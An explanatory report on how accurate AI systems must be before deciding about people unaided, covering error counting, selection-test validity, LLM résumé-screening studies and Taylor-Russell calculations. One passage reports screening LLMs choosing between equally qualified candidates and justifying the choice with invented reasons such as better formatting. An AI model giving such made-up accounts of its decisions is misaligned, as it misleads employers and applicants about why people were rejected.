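# How accurate must an AI system be before it may decide about people unaided?

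## Unaided decisions and the ways to count their errors

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people. Employers use it to score job applicants, public agencies to pick out benefit claims that may be fraudulent, and hospitals to read scans. Often a member of staff reviews each case before the AI system's decision takes effect. A decision that takes effect without this review is called unaided. Before an organisation lets a system decide unaided, it needs some idea of how accurate the system should be, and personnel psychologists, doctors, examiners and legislators have reached different answers.

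Much of the concern is about adverse decisions, which flag or penalise a person, or refuse or withhold something from them. A system can make a wrongful adverse decision, as when an honest claimant loses a payment, or a wrongful favourable one, as when a fraudulent claim goes through. The two errors affect different people and rarely do equal harm, so a combined count doesn't show who was harmed or how badly.

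### Who makes the decision

AI can advise a person who decides, propose decisions that a person reviews, or decide unaided. Hiring has examples of each, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spent much of 2025 asking employers about them.

*Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's March 2026 report, describes a tool that advises a recruiter. It ranks candidates on their answers to interview questions, and the recruiter then goes through every score, profile and answer, with the CVs available, before deciding who goes forward. In another example, the tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the employer has trained the hiring manager to review all the scores before rejecting anyone. A manager who does this is reviewing the AI's decisions. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026)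 describes an unaided decision. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while an applicant below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter can look at the application.

A decision that a person is supposed to review can easily become an unaided one. The manager in the red-amber-green example concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, because nobody with the authority to change the outcome gave it any real thought. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a "gate", a person whose contribution is needed for any decision to be made, from a "switch", a person who can stop or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead. Under this purely causal test, unlike the ICO's, the manager still has a part in the decision as a gate, however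 routine the click. Baum and Laux accept, though, that being in the right causal position is not enough for effective oversight. The ICO's approach seems more useful for counting errors, since a manager who does not read the file will not catch the mistake in it.

Baum and Laux do settle how a rejection can be unaided when a person makes the final hire. The classification depends on which decision is being considered. No one is hired without a manager's approval, but the earlier choice of whom to turn away may involve no person at all. The ICO's *Key findings* include a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Suppose such a company let software cut the field to 500 and had managers read those files carefully. People would then make all 100 hires, but software would make 9,500 of the 9,900 rejections (96%).

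It is unclear how common this is. According to the *Introduction* to the same report, the ICO contacted 37 employers and concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions. Most of the 37 thought the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them. The ICO had picked employers that looked likely to use these tools, so the 16 out of 37 cannot be generalised to the whole economy. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

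Other fields classify autonomy differently. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that describe medical services in the United States, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous software. The autonomous category includes some software that does not decide unaided. At its first level, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a doctor must still accept or reject. At the second level, a doctor has a chance to stop the action before it happens. At the third, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses a finer scale, with five levels that range from a user who operates the system to one who only observes it.

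### One table of 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit and 10 of the claims are fraudulent. An AI system refuses the claims it flags as fraud and pays the rest, without an official reviewing its decisions first. Every basic measure of performance can be calculated from a table of figures like these.

| | Fraudulent claim | Honest claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | 9 | 99 (wrongful adverse decisions) | 108 |
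| Cleared and paid | 1 (wrongful favourable decision) | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

| Measure | Meaning | In this table |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all people considered who have the condition (here, a fraudulent claim) | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| Selection ratio | Share of applicants whom the system accepts | 892 / 1,000 = 89.2% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the system flags | 9 / 10 = 90% |
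| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the system clears | 891 / 990 = 90% |
| Predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the condition | 9 / 108 = 8.3% |
| Overall accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |

Sensitivity and predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the 9 correctly flagged claims as their numerator. Sensitivity divides that number by all the claims that should have been flagged, while predictive value divides it by all the claims the system did flag. A claimant who has just been refused, or an official deciding whether to stand behind the refusal, needs the predictive value, because they know what the system decided but not whether it was right. The negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared people who were cleared correctly, is 891 out of 892 here. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021)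 explain in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* that sensitivity and specificity are usually treated as stable features of a test, while predictive values change with the base rate, so most flags can be wrong when a condition is rare, even if the test is good.

Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other as the cut-off moves. Monaghan and colleagues use the records of 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy to ask how well an earlier measurement, PSA density (the level of a prostate protein in the blood, divided by the size of the gland), would have picked out those with significant cancer. A cut-off of 0.08 gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%, while a cut-off of 0.15 gives 72% and 57%. A developer who quotes only the sensitivity or only the specificity therefore tells the buyer very little.

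The standard terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing in decisions about people, because which error harms the person depends on what the system counts as positive. In fraud detection, a false positive is an honest claimant whom the system flags. In the example CV filter in the ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), "positive" means qualified, so a person wrongly turned away is a false negative. The term "wrongful adverse decision" covers both cases.

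### Why 99% accuracy can mean nothing

A system that clears everybody would pay all 990 honest claims correctly and all 10 fraudulent ones wrongly. Its overall accuracy would be 99%, against 90% for the system in the table, but it would detect no fraud. The ICO makes the same point with email. If 90% of messages are spam, a filter that labels everything spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine message.

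The reason is visible in the formula:

accuracy = (sensitivity × base rate) + (specificity × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate of 1%, specificity counts 99 times as much as sensitivity toward overall accuracy. A system that clears everyone has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, so it is 99% accurate.

Compared with clearing everyone, each correct flag adds one right decision and each wrong flag takes one away, so a real system is more accurate only if more than half of its flags are correct. This strong condition implicitly assumes that refusing an honest claim is exactly as bad as paying a fraudulent one. Hardly anyone who runs a benefit system or a cancer clinic believes that the two kinds of error they can make are equally bad. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) state the objection more formally in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical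 decisions*. Unless the decision-maker acts at a probability of exactly 50%, accuracy is what statisticians call an improper measure, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can outscore one with the right ones.

The prostate data show how misleading accuracy can be as a measure of a real test. At the 0.08 cut-off, the PSA density test classified 752 of the 2,162 men correctly, an accuracy of 35%. Telling every man that he had no significant cancer would have been 77% accurate, but it would have missed all 499 significant cancers, while the test missed 10.

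### Scores and the validity coefficient

Studies of hiring often report no such table. An employer has a test score for each applicant and, later, some measure of how well the person did the job. This measure is called the criterion, the outcome the employer is trying to predict. The validity coefficient, written r, is the correlation between the score and the criterion. It is 0 when the score has no straight-line relation to performance and 1 when performance rises with the score in a perfect straight line. Values in between show how much of an advantage on the test typically carries over to the job. At r = .50, people who score one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above average on the test typically perform half a standard deviation above average at work.

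*Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* (Allred, 1991) plots the job performance of 1,000 imaginary people against their test scores, both on a scale from 0 to 50. When the correlation (r) between the two is .96, high scorers perform well, low scorers perform badly, and there is little scatter. At .52, the points still tilt upward but spread widely. At .19, the tilt has almost gone, and people who scored 3 and people who scored 43 both range from the very worst performance to the very best. Published correlations for hiring methods are closer to .52 and .19 than to .96.

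A vertical line at the score needed to get through and a horizontal line at the performance that counts as success divide the scatter plot into the four cells of the two-by-two table. Allred counts performance above 25 as success. When r is .52, 79% of people in the top band of scores and 14% of those in the bottom band succeed, so a filter that rejected only the bottom band would be wrong about one in seven of the people it rejected. When r is .19, 67% of the top band and 41% of the bottom band succeed, and the same filter would be wrong about two in five.

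The coefficient has a limitation too, because it averages over the whole range of scores. Two of Allred's plots have the same r of .65. In one, high scorers all do well and low scorers do anything from terribly to superbly. In the other, low scorers perform predictably and high scorers vary. An employer worried about bad hires would want the test in the first plot, while an applicant worried about an unfair rejection would much prefer the second. Neither could tell the tests apart from r alone.

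### What else an answer depends on

Nobody can say whether a system is accurate enough without also knowing the base rate, the harm each error causes, the available alternative and the quality of the evidence.

The base rate can change a system's predictive value even when its accuracy stays the same. If the system from the table, with its 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, were used in an office where 300 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, its overall accuracy would still be 90%. But it would flag 270 fraudulent claims and 70 honest ones, raising the predictive value from 8% to 79%.

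How serious each kind of error is remains a matter of judgement, and test results can't settle experts' disagreements about it. Van Calster and colleagues describe discussions with clinicians from several countries about how likely cancer must be before a woman with an ovarian tumour should have the more extensive operation. The answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a clinician who chooses 40% accepts up to three for every two.

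A system should at least do better than treating everybody the same way, which is the minimum Van Calster and colleagues set for calling a model clinically useful. Which uniform treatment to compare it with depends on what would happen without the system. All the men in the prostate data had a biopsy, so the realistic comparison for PSA density is a biopsy for everyone. Compared with that, the test would have spared 263 men without significant cancer a biopsy, but missed 10 cancers. For a company with 10,000 applications, the alternative may be a recruiter who skims them and also has an error rate.

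The quality of the evidence is probably the hardest of the four to get right. In hiring, half the cells of the table are usually empty, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. Allred avoids this problem by assuming that the employer tests everyone and hires without regard to the score, which few employers would do. Sometimes there is no truth to check against. A hospital can learn whether a tumour was malignant, but whether a social media post is offensive is a matter of opinion. The ICO warns that in such cases a system may look highly accurate when it only reproduces the average view of the people who labelled its data. The ICO also notes that accuracy can fall after deployment as the population changes or as people adapt to the system.

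Reliability, the consistency with which a procedure scores the same person twice, is easier to test because the tester doesn't need to know which score is correct. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International set up ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms and sent each listing an identical CV. *Humanless Resources?*, the group's report, found that the scores varied on both platforms, and that on one of them, Talenteria, they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. The test was small, but if the same CV for the same job earns an interview once and a rejection once, one of the two decisions is wrong, however well the applicant would have done the job.

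Even a full table with good figures can mislead once people act on the predictions. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that prediction models can make patients worse off and still perform well after deployment. They call these cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. A model predicts that a patient will do badly, the doctors withhold treatment, the patient does badly, and the case goes into the table as a correct prediction.

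## How well selection methods predict performance

Psychologists were measuring how well tests and interviews predict job performance long before AI screening tools were sold, and their estimates give buyers a baseline for comparison. These estimates have fallen a good deal in recent years. That makes the established methods easier for an AI system to match, but it also suggests that those methods misjudge more people than previously thought.

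### The estimates of 1998 and 2022

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of 85 years of research was the standard reference for two decades. In it, three methods had validity coefficients above .50: work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job; cognitive ability tests; and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale.

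In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reexamined the evidence and lowered the typical validity estimate by .10 to .20. They listed the old and new figures side by side in a follow-up for practitioners, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Lower 80% credibility value |
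|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Biodata, empirically keyed | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

Biodata are answers to questions about a person's past. "Empirically keyed" means the scorer weights each answer by how well it predicted performance in earlier data. The last column gives the value that validity should exceed in nine settings out of ten.

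Structured interviews now rank first, and methods built around a particular job generally do better than general measures of ability or personality. Cognitive ability tests have since fallen further. A newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, which Sackett and colleagues cite, puts their coefficient at .23, whereas the 1998 figure rested entirely on studies that are now at least 50 years old. The newer analysis suggests that cognitive ability may have mattered more in the manufacturing jobs that dominated the old data than it does in today's team-based work.

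The table has no row for CV screening. The closest entries are years of experience, at .07, and biodata, at .38 when its weights come from past data and .22 when experts choose them. An AI system that reads CVs works with much the same information. It may extract more from a CV than a count of years, but these figures are no reason to expect a very high coefficient from a CV alone.

### The dispute over range restriction

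Much of the drop comes from the way researchers correct for range restriction. Suppose a company tests its applicants, hires the highest scorers and a year later correlates their scores with their performance. The low scorers are missing from the data, so the correlation among the people hired is weaker than it would have been among everyone who applied. Researchers can estimate the missing part. In the simplest case, where the company hired on the test score alone, the formula is:

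corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. An observed correlation of .25 rises to .35 after correction if employees' scores are 70% as spread out as applicants', but only to .28 if they are 90% as spread out.

The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on U, which researchers can't calculate from most studies. They can calculate it from a predictive study, which tests applicants and later measures how well those hired perform. But about 80% of the studies are concurrent, meaning that the researcher tests people who already work for the company and never sees the applicants' scores. Earlier reviewers applied the large corrections from predictive studies to both kinds. Sackett and colleagues object that the employees in a concurrent study were hired by some other method, so their scores on the new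 test should be spread almost as widely as those of applicants, and a large correction inflates the result. Where Sackett's team had no sound basis for estimating the restriction, they made no correction and accepted that the figure might be somewhat low.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) reply in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that range restriction in concurrent studies can be severe. They argue that whatever a company originally used to choose its staff may correlate very strongly with the new test, and that it is not unusual for a company to hire 30% or fewer of its applicants. They also reanalysed the 2022 data and concluded that one of the correction methods used there had understated the restriction.

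Sackett and colleagues accept that such cases occur, but doubt that the average study in the old reviews was one of them, since it would have needed both a very close match between the old and new selection methods and a very selective employer. Their view seems more plausible, because companies usually choose people on several grounds, including managers' unrecorded impressions. But the missing records make it hard to show that a small correction is right, as well as hard to justify a large one. The true averages may lie between the two columns.

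A more radical commentary, *Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions*, holds that corrected validities are unusable in practice because the real world contains both measurement error and range restriction. That goes too far for a screener, which scores everyone who applies, so the employer needs the correlation across all applicants, if it can be estimated. The objection does apply to a vendor who quotes a corrected coefficient without the observed one, because the buyer cannot tell how much of the figure rests on assumptions.

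The dispute matters less than it may seem when deciding whether to let a system reject people unaided, because even a coefficient of .51 leaves about 74% of the variation in performance unexplained, and .42 leaves about 82%.

### Differences between settings and combinations of methods

Validity also varies widely between employers. Structured interviews have a mean validity of .42, with an 80% credibility interval from .18 to .66, so Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the figure as ".42, plus or minus .24". Some of this spread probably arises because some companies train their interviewers and design their questions carefully while others take shortcuts. Some comes from how studies measure job performance, which may be with a detailed appraisal or a single overall rating.

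A cautious employer might therefore prefer biodata to structured interviews. Its mean validity is slightly lower, at .38, but the bottom of its interval is .26, compared with .18 for structured interviews. The same reasoning should make buyers wary when an AI vendor cites the published validity of structured interviews to support an automated one, because an employer can't tell from that average even how well its own human interviewers predict performance.

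Combining selection methods makes up for most of the validity lost in the revision. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every possible combination of five common predictors, including each one alone. The mean was .51 with the older validity values and .47 with the new ones. A composite of six predictors reached .61, compared with .66 before. These figures are calculated from average correlations, not measured at a company that used all six predictors, but they set a demanding standard for AI. An AI screener that replaces one weak step in a hiring process may improve it, but using the same screener instead of a full set of methods could make hiring considerably worse.

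### Why reliability caps validity

A score can't predict performance well if it mostly reflects chance. In classical test theory, a score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores. Random error correlates with nothing, so it can only dilute the relation between score and criterion:

r = (correlation of the true score with the criterion) × √reliability

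The correlation in brackets can't be greater than 1, so r can never exceed the square root of the reliability. A reliability of .90 caps validity at .95, and one of .50 caps it at .71.

The performance ratings used to evaluate a selection test also contain errors. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and Sackett and colleagues used a mean reliability of .60 for the ratings. At that reliability, even a perfect test could correlate no higher than .77 with them. To estimate how well a test predicts performance itself, rather than one supervisor's view of it, Sackett and colleagues divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. They rightly don't correct for errors in the test score, because an employer has to decide using the score it has.

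The cap rarely limits a selection method's validity in practice. A score with a reliability of only .25 could in theory reach a validity of .50, which is above every 2022 average in the table. Low reliability has a larger effect on decisions about individual applicants. The typical error in one person's score, called the standard error of measurement, is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). On a test with a standard deviation of 10, the error is 3.2 points at a reliability of .90 and 5.5 points at .70. If the errors follow a normal curve, an applicant whose true score is three points above the pass mark would fail about 17% of the time on the more reliable test and 29% of the time on the less reliable one.

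### The conventional bars for tests

A 1999 guide for employers from the U.S. Department of Labor puts both kinds of coefficient into bands.

| Reliability | Interpretation | Validity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| .90 and up | Excellent | Above .35 | Very beneficial |
| .80 to .89 | Good | .21 to .35 | Likely to be useful |
| .70 to .79 | Adequate | .11 to .20 | Depends on circumstances |
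| Below .70 | May have limited applicability | Below .11 | Unlikely to be useful |

By these standards, a structured interview of average validity is very beneficial and a cognitive ability test is likely to be useful, while the usefulness of an unstructured interview depends on circumstances. The department warns employers not to choose or reject a test on its reliability coefficient alone. A reliable test can still be invalid. For example, a program that scored applicants by the length of their surnames would be perfectly consistent but would not predict their performance.

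The validity bands describe the correlation between test scores and job performance, so they can't be compared with the 95% accuracy advertised for some AI systems. A coefficient of .25 looks low beside that figure, but it is useful to an employer because choosing slightly better people over many hires beats choosing at random. The bands set no limit on how many capable applicants a test may turn away, so they can't serve as the standard for letting a system reject people unaided. There is still little case for letting a system that falls below them decide anything.

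### AI scores and job performance

The most direct evidence on an AI screener comes from HireVue, a company that sells automated video interviews. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company built and tested its scoring models. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. Thirty trained evaluators rated real applicants' recorded answers on competencies such as problem solving and dependability. The developers then trained models to reproduce those ratings from transcripts, leaving out faces and tone of voice. The models' scores correlated .66 with the human ratings. When candidates took an interview on the same competency twice, the two scores correlated .72 on average, which is adequate by the standards in the Department of Labor's guide.

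The developers then compared the scores with measures of job performance for 1,124 people at five organisations. The correlations ranged from .20 for maintenance workers to .27 for call centre workers, with a weighted average of .24. Liff and colleagues did not statistically correct these correlations, so they are best compared with the uncorrected average for human-rated structured interviews, which is .32. Automated scoring therefore seems somewhat less accurate but still useful. The comparison is loose because no human interviewers rated the people in these five samples.

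Other machine-learning models have had similar results. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, counts nearly 20 studies in leading journals since 2016. Several tested their scores against performance or staff turnover, including studies of schoolteachers' applications and of assessments for managers and warehouse workers. Campion concludes that machine learning predicts performance as well as existing procedures or better, with coefficients comparable to those of mental ability tests, which he puts at about .20 uncorrected and .40 corrected. The uncorrected figure fits the HireVue results. The corrected figure is well above the newer estimates of .31 and .23 for ability tests, so matching existing procedures is a lower standard than it was when .40 seemed right.

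Most of this work concerns models that developers trained for this purpose on applicants' data. Many employers now use large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, without any such training. No known study from 2025 or 2026 correlates an AI system's scores of job applicants with their later job performance, though two pieces of work come close.

In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a working paper by Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, 130 students and 88 working adults typed answers to a chatbot's interview questions. Adding machine-derived personality scores, including some from an LLM, to a personality questionnaire improved the prediction of how much participants went beyond their formal duties. But the participants reported that behaviour themselves, in the same study, and were not applying for a job. Couvillion (2025) reports in a dissertation,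 *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, that competency scores from an LLM added more to the prediction of a criterion than scores from a purpose-built model. Auburn University has embargoed the full text for five years, so outsiders can't yet check how strong the prediction was.

An employer that lets an LLM reject applicants relies on a method with no published validity coefficient. Even careful selection methods have coefficients ranging from .18 to .66. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, recommends testing how much such a system adds to a strong existing procedure, such as a structured interview or a work sample, and not just to a weak prompt.

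### Testing screeners on résumés with a known answer

Without performance data, researchers can still test whether a model can identify better résumés, but they need to know which résumés are better. Agreement with recruiters can't establish this, because recruiters make mistakes too. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by creating the résumés used in the test.

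The study used LLMs to list the required and preferred qualifications in 186 real job advertisements. For each advertisement, it generated a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. Removing one, two or three of these produced a worse candidate, and adding one, two or three preferred qualifications produced a better one. One candidate in each pair had all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more, so the right choice was clear. Nine LLMs had to choose a candidate from each pair or decline to choose.

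The table shows, for five of the models, the share of pairs in which each picked the better candidate. Where there are two figures, the result depended on which of two LLMs had written the résumés.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
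| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The best models had little trouble with large differences between applicants but struggled with small ones, which Castleman and colleagues suspect are common among applicants for competitive jobs. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger and newer models did better within the test, so current ones would probably score higher.

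Most of the failures were less harmful than they appear in the table. For the median model, 93% of errors were refusals to choose and only 7% were choices of the worse candidate. Llama 3.3 70B's score in the first column is no better than chance, but 94% of its errors were refusals. GPT-5 picked the worse candidate in fewer than 1% of pairs. A refusal does no harm if a recruiter then reads both files, but a system that decides unaided has nobody to pass them to. If the employer forces it to choose, some of those refusals will become wrong choices.

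The researchers also tested whether models would decline to choose between equally qualified candidates, which was the correct response. They reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave each version a name, award or membership that suggested a particular race and gender. Most models declined in fewer than 90% of pairs that contained such signals, and some of the smaller ones usually picked a candidate. The models occasionally justified the choice with an invented reason, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same. When they had to choose, the models generally chose white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

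The "criterion validity" that Castleman and colleagues report is the share of correct choices, not a correlation with job performance. A model that scored 100% would have shown that it can recognise which candidate has more of the listed qualifications, but not that this candidate would do the job better. A sensible-looking requirement may predict very little about performance, as the .07 correlation for years of experience shows. Real applicants are also harder to compare, since one may have the better degree and another the longer record. When the researchers used adapted versions of real résumés from Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average.

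### Changes in presentation

A good screener should also reach the same decision when an applicant presents the same facts differently. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. Each résumé had five versions: a plain bulleted list, one with redundant wording added, one with the bullets turned into paragraphs, one polished as an AI writing assistant would do it, and one imitating the jumbled text software produces when it extracts a badly laid-out file. An automatic check threw out any version that had lost a required fact or gained a skill.

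Six small LLMs scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs. Changing the presentation altered the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of the comparisons, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs, but 29.6% of its decisions changed when the presentation did.

In about a fifth of the pairs behind these rates, the two candidates were of the same standard, so a small shift in either score could change the result. A move from a tie to a narrow lead also counted as a change. Some changes corrected an earlier mistake. The largest model had only about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so Chen and Xiao's results don't show how the much larger commercial systems would behave.

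*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) suggests that larger models still have this problem. It tested nine leading models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on answers to interview questions and found that scores were unreliable when the same model rated the same material again. The models also used so little of the five-point scale that it worked like a scale of about two points, which leaves an employer little basis for ranking the people in the middle.

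In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four LLMs picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. The appropriate cut-off on a 100-point suitability score ranged from 53 to 73 depending on the model. An employer that switched models but kept a pass mark of 60 could therefore reject different people for the same job.

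## From predictive validity to correct decisions and money

An employer cannot tell from a validity coefficient alone how many of its decisions will be right. In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published a way to work that out, and *Utility Analysis Methods for Personnel Selection* (2026), a software package for researchers and employers, includes it. Other researchers have converted the same coefficient into an amount of money. The two calculations can give very different impressions of the same selection procedure, because a procedure that earns an employer millions may misjudge more than a third of applicants.

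### The Taylor–Russell method

The method needs the validity coefficient, the base rate and the selection ratio. The base rate here is the share of applicants who would succeed in the job if hired.

In a scatter plot like Allred's, the selection ratio sets the pass mark, the base rate sets the standard for success, and the validity coefficient sets the amount of scatter. Taylor and Russell assumed a bivariate normal distribution. In such a distribution, scores and performance each follow a normal curve, and average performance rises in a straight line with the score, with the same amount of scatter at every score. Under that assumption, the three numbers are enough to calculate how many people fall into each of the four cells. The success ratio is the proportion of accepted people who are suitable.

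The package's guide to the method, *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, has an example in which half the applicants are suitable, the employer accepts the top fifth, and r is .35. Out of 1,000 applicants, the employer accepts 200, of whom 139 are suitable, a success ratio of 70% compared with 50% for hiring at random.

An employer can raise this figure by accepting fewer people, without finding a better test. If half the applicants are suitable and r is .42, the success ratio is 64% when the employer accepts the top half and 83% when it accepts the top 5%. So a vendor's claim that 83% of the people its software chose succeeded means little unless the buyer also knows how many people applied and how many of them were suitable.

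A low base rate has the opposite effect. In O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables*, which reprints the 1939 figures, a test with an r of .15 gives a success ratio of only 9% when 5% of people are satisfactory and the employer takes the top 5% of scorers. The tables define the base rate as the share of present employees the employer considers satisfactory. Those employees have already been selected in some way, so the share among applicants is probably lower, and an employer that uses the staff figure will expect too many successes.

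Many employers use several filters in a row. The guide also works through an example with two tests, which have validities of .40 and .35 and a correlation of .30 with each other. Half the applicants are suitable, and half pass each test. 30% of applicants pass both tests, and about 71% of those are suitable, but 58% of all suitable applicants fail at least one test.

### When half are suitable and half get in

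The calculation usually needs a computer or a printed table, but it has a simple solution when half the applicants are suitable and the employer accepts half.

Measure scores and performance from their averages, so that the pass mark and the standard for success are both zero. *Number of Sign Changes* (2019) gives the well-known formula for the chance that two such variables are both above zero, which is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, with the arcsine in radians. Dividing this by the half of applicants who get in gives:

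success ratio = 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

The chance that both variables are below zero is the same, so the formula also gives the share of all decisions that are correct. Sensitivity and specificity also equal this share. The table applies the formula to the 2022 validity estimates.

| Procedure | r | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 0 | 50% |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | 56% |
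| Cognitive ability test | .31 | 60% |
| Structured interview | .42 | 64% |
| Composite of six predictors | .61 | 71% |
| Needed for 90% correct | .95 | 90% |

When validity is low, each extra .10 raises the share of correct decisions by only about three percentage points. An average structured interview, the best single method in the 2022 estimates, misjudges 36% of applicants. Half of those misjudged are suitable people whom the employer turns away.

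Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, explains another way to read these percentages, which Dunlap proposed in 1994. If an employer picks two applicants at random, the percentage is the chance that the one with the higher score will also be the better performer. In Wuensch's example, which uses data from 1896, the heights of fathers and sons had a correlation of .40, and the taller of two fathers had the taller son 63% of the time. Using an average structured interview to choose between two applicants is therefore about as reliable as using fathers' heights to guess which of two men is taller.

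No method in the table would reach 90% accuracy, and an employer could not verify that level with ordinary performance ratings. Even a perfect test would correlate at most about .77 with one supervisor's ratings, so the test and the supervisor would agree on only 78% of applicants.

The formula fits simulated data well. In Allred's data, a pass mark in the middle of the scale gives 56% correct decisions at an r of .19 and 90% at .96, and the formula gives 56% and 91%. But the formula also assumes that wrongful acceptances and rejections are equally common. In each of Allred's two lopsided data sets with an r of .65, nearly all errors are of one kind.

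### Scarcity and error

Employers often turn away suitable people because there are too few jobs. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places and 500 of them are suitable. A perfect selector would fill every place with a suitable person and still reject the other 450 suitable people. The table compares a perfect selector with random choice and a procedure whose validity is .42.

| | Random choice | r = .42 | Perfect selector |
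|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people accepted | 25 | 41 | 50 |
| Unsuitable people accepted | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Suitable people rejected | 475 | 459 | 450 |
| Share of rejected people who are suitable | 50% | 48% | 47% |

Every unsuitable person who gets in takes a place from a suitable one, so the rejections of suitable people divide into two parts:

suitable people rejected = (suitable people − places) + unsuitable people accepted

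With an r of .42, a better system could have helped only nine of the 459 people rejected. Hiring the other 450 would have required more jobs.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The perfect selector accepts 50 suitable people and rejects 500 unsuitable ones, so its decisions match people's suitability in 550 of 1,000 cases. This 55% accuracy is slightly lower than the 56% for an unstructured interview when half the applicants are suitable and half get in. A rejection is also weak evidence about an applicant, since nearly half of the rejected people are suitable however good the selector is.

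The number of errors is much larger if the employer wants the 50 best performers rather than any 50 suitable people. With an r of .42, only about 10 of the best 50 would get in. The other 40 or so would lose their places to weaker applicants, most of whom would still do the job well enough. The employer therefore has to choose between these standards before anyone can count its wrongful rejections.

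Scarcity doesn't explain refusals where places are unlimited. A benefits agency can pay every honest claimant, so each honest claim it refuses as fraudulent is an error. A CV filter is somewhere in between, because the employer chooses how many applications its managers will read and could often ask them to read more.

### From validity to money

The usual formula for the financial value of a selection procedure is named after Hubert Brogden, who published the main idea in the 1940s, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who developed it in 1965. *Continuous and monetary utility*, another guide from the software package, sets out the reasoning.

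Start with scores and performance in standard deviations from the applicants' average. If the relation between them is a straight line, a person who scores x is expected to perform at r × x. The average performance of the people hired is therefore r times their average score. Multiplying this by the value of one standard deviation of performance, in money per year, gives the expected annual gain from each hire compared with hiring at random. The employer then multiplies by the number of people hired and subtracts the cost of testing everyone who applied:

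gain = number selected × r × standard deviation of performance in money × mean standard score of those selected − cost

If people stay for several years, the first part is also multiplied by the number of years. If scores follow a normal curve, the mean standard score depends only on the selection ratio. It equals the height of the curve at the pass mark divided by the share of applicants above that mark. For the top fifth, this is 0.28 / 0.20, or 1.40.

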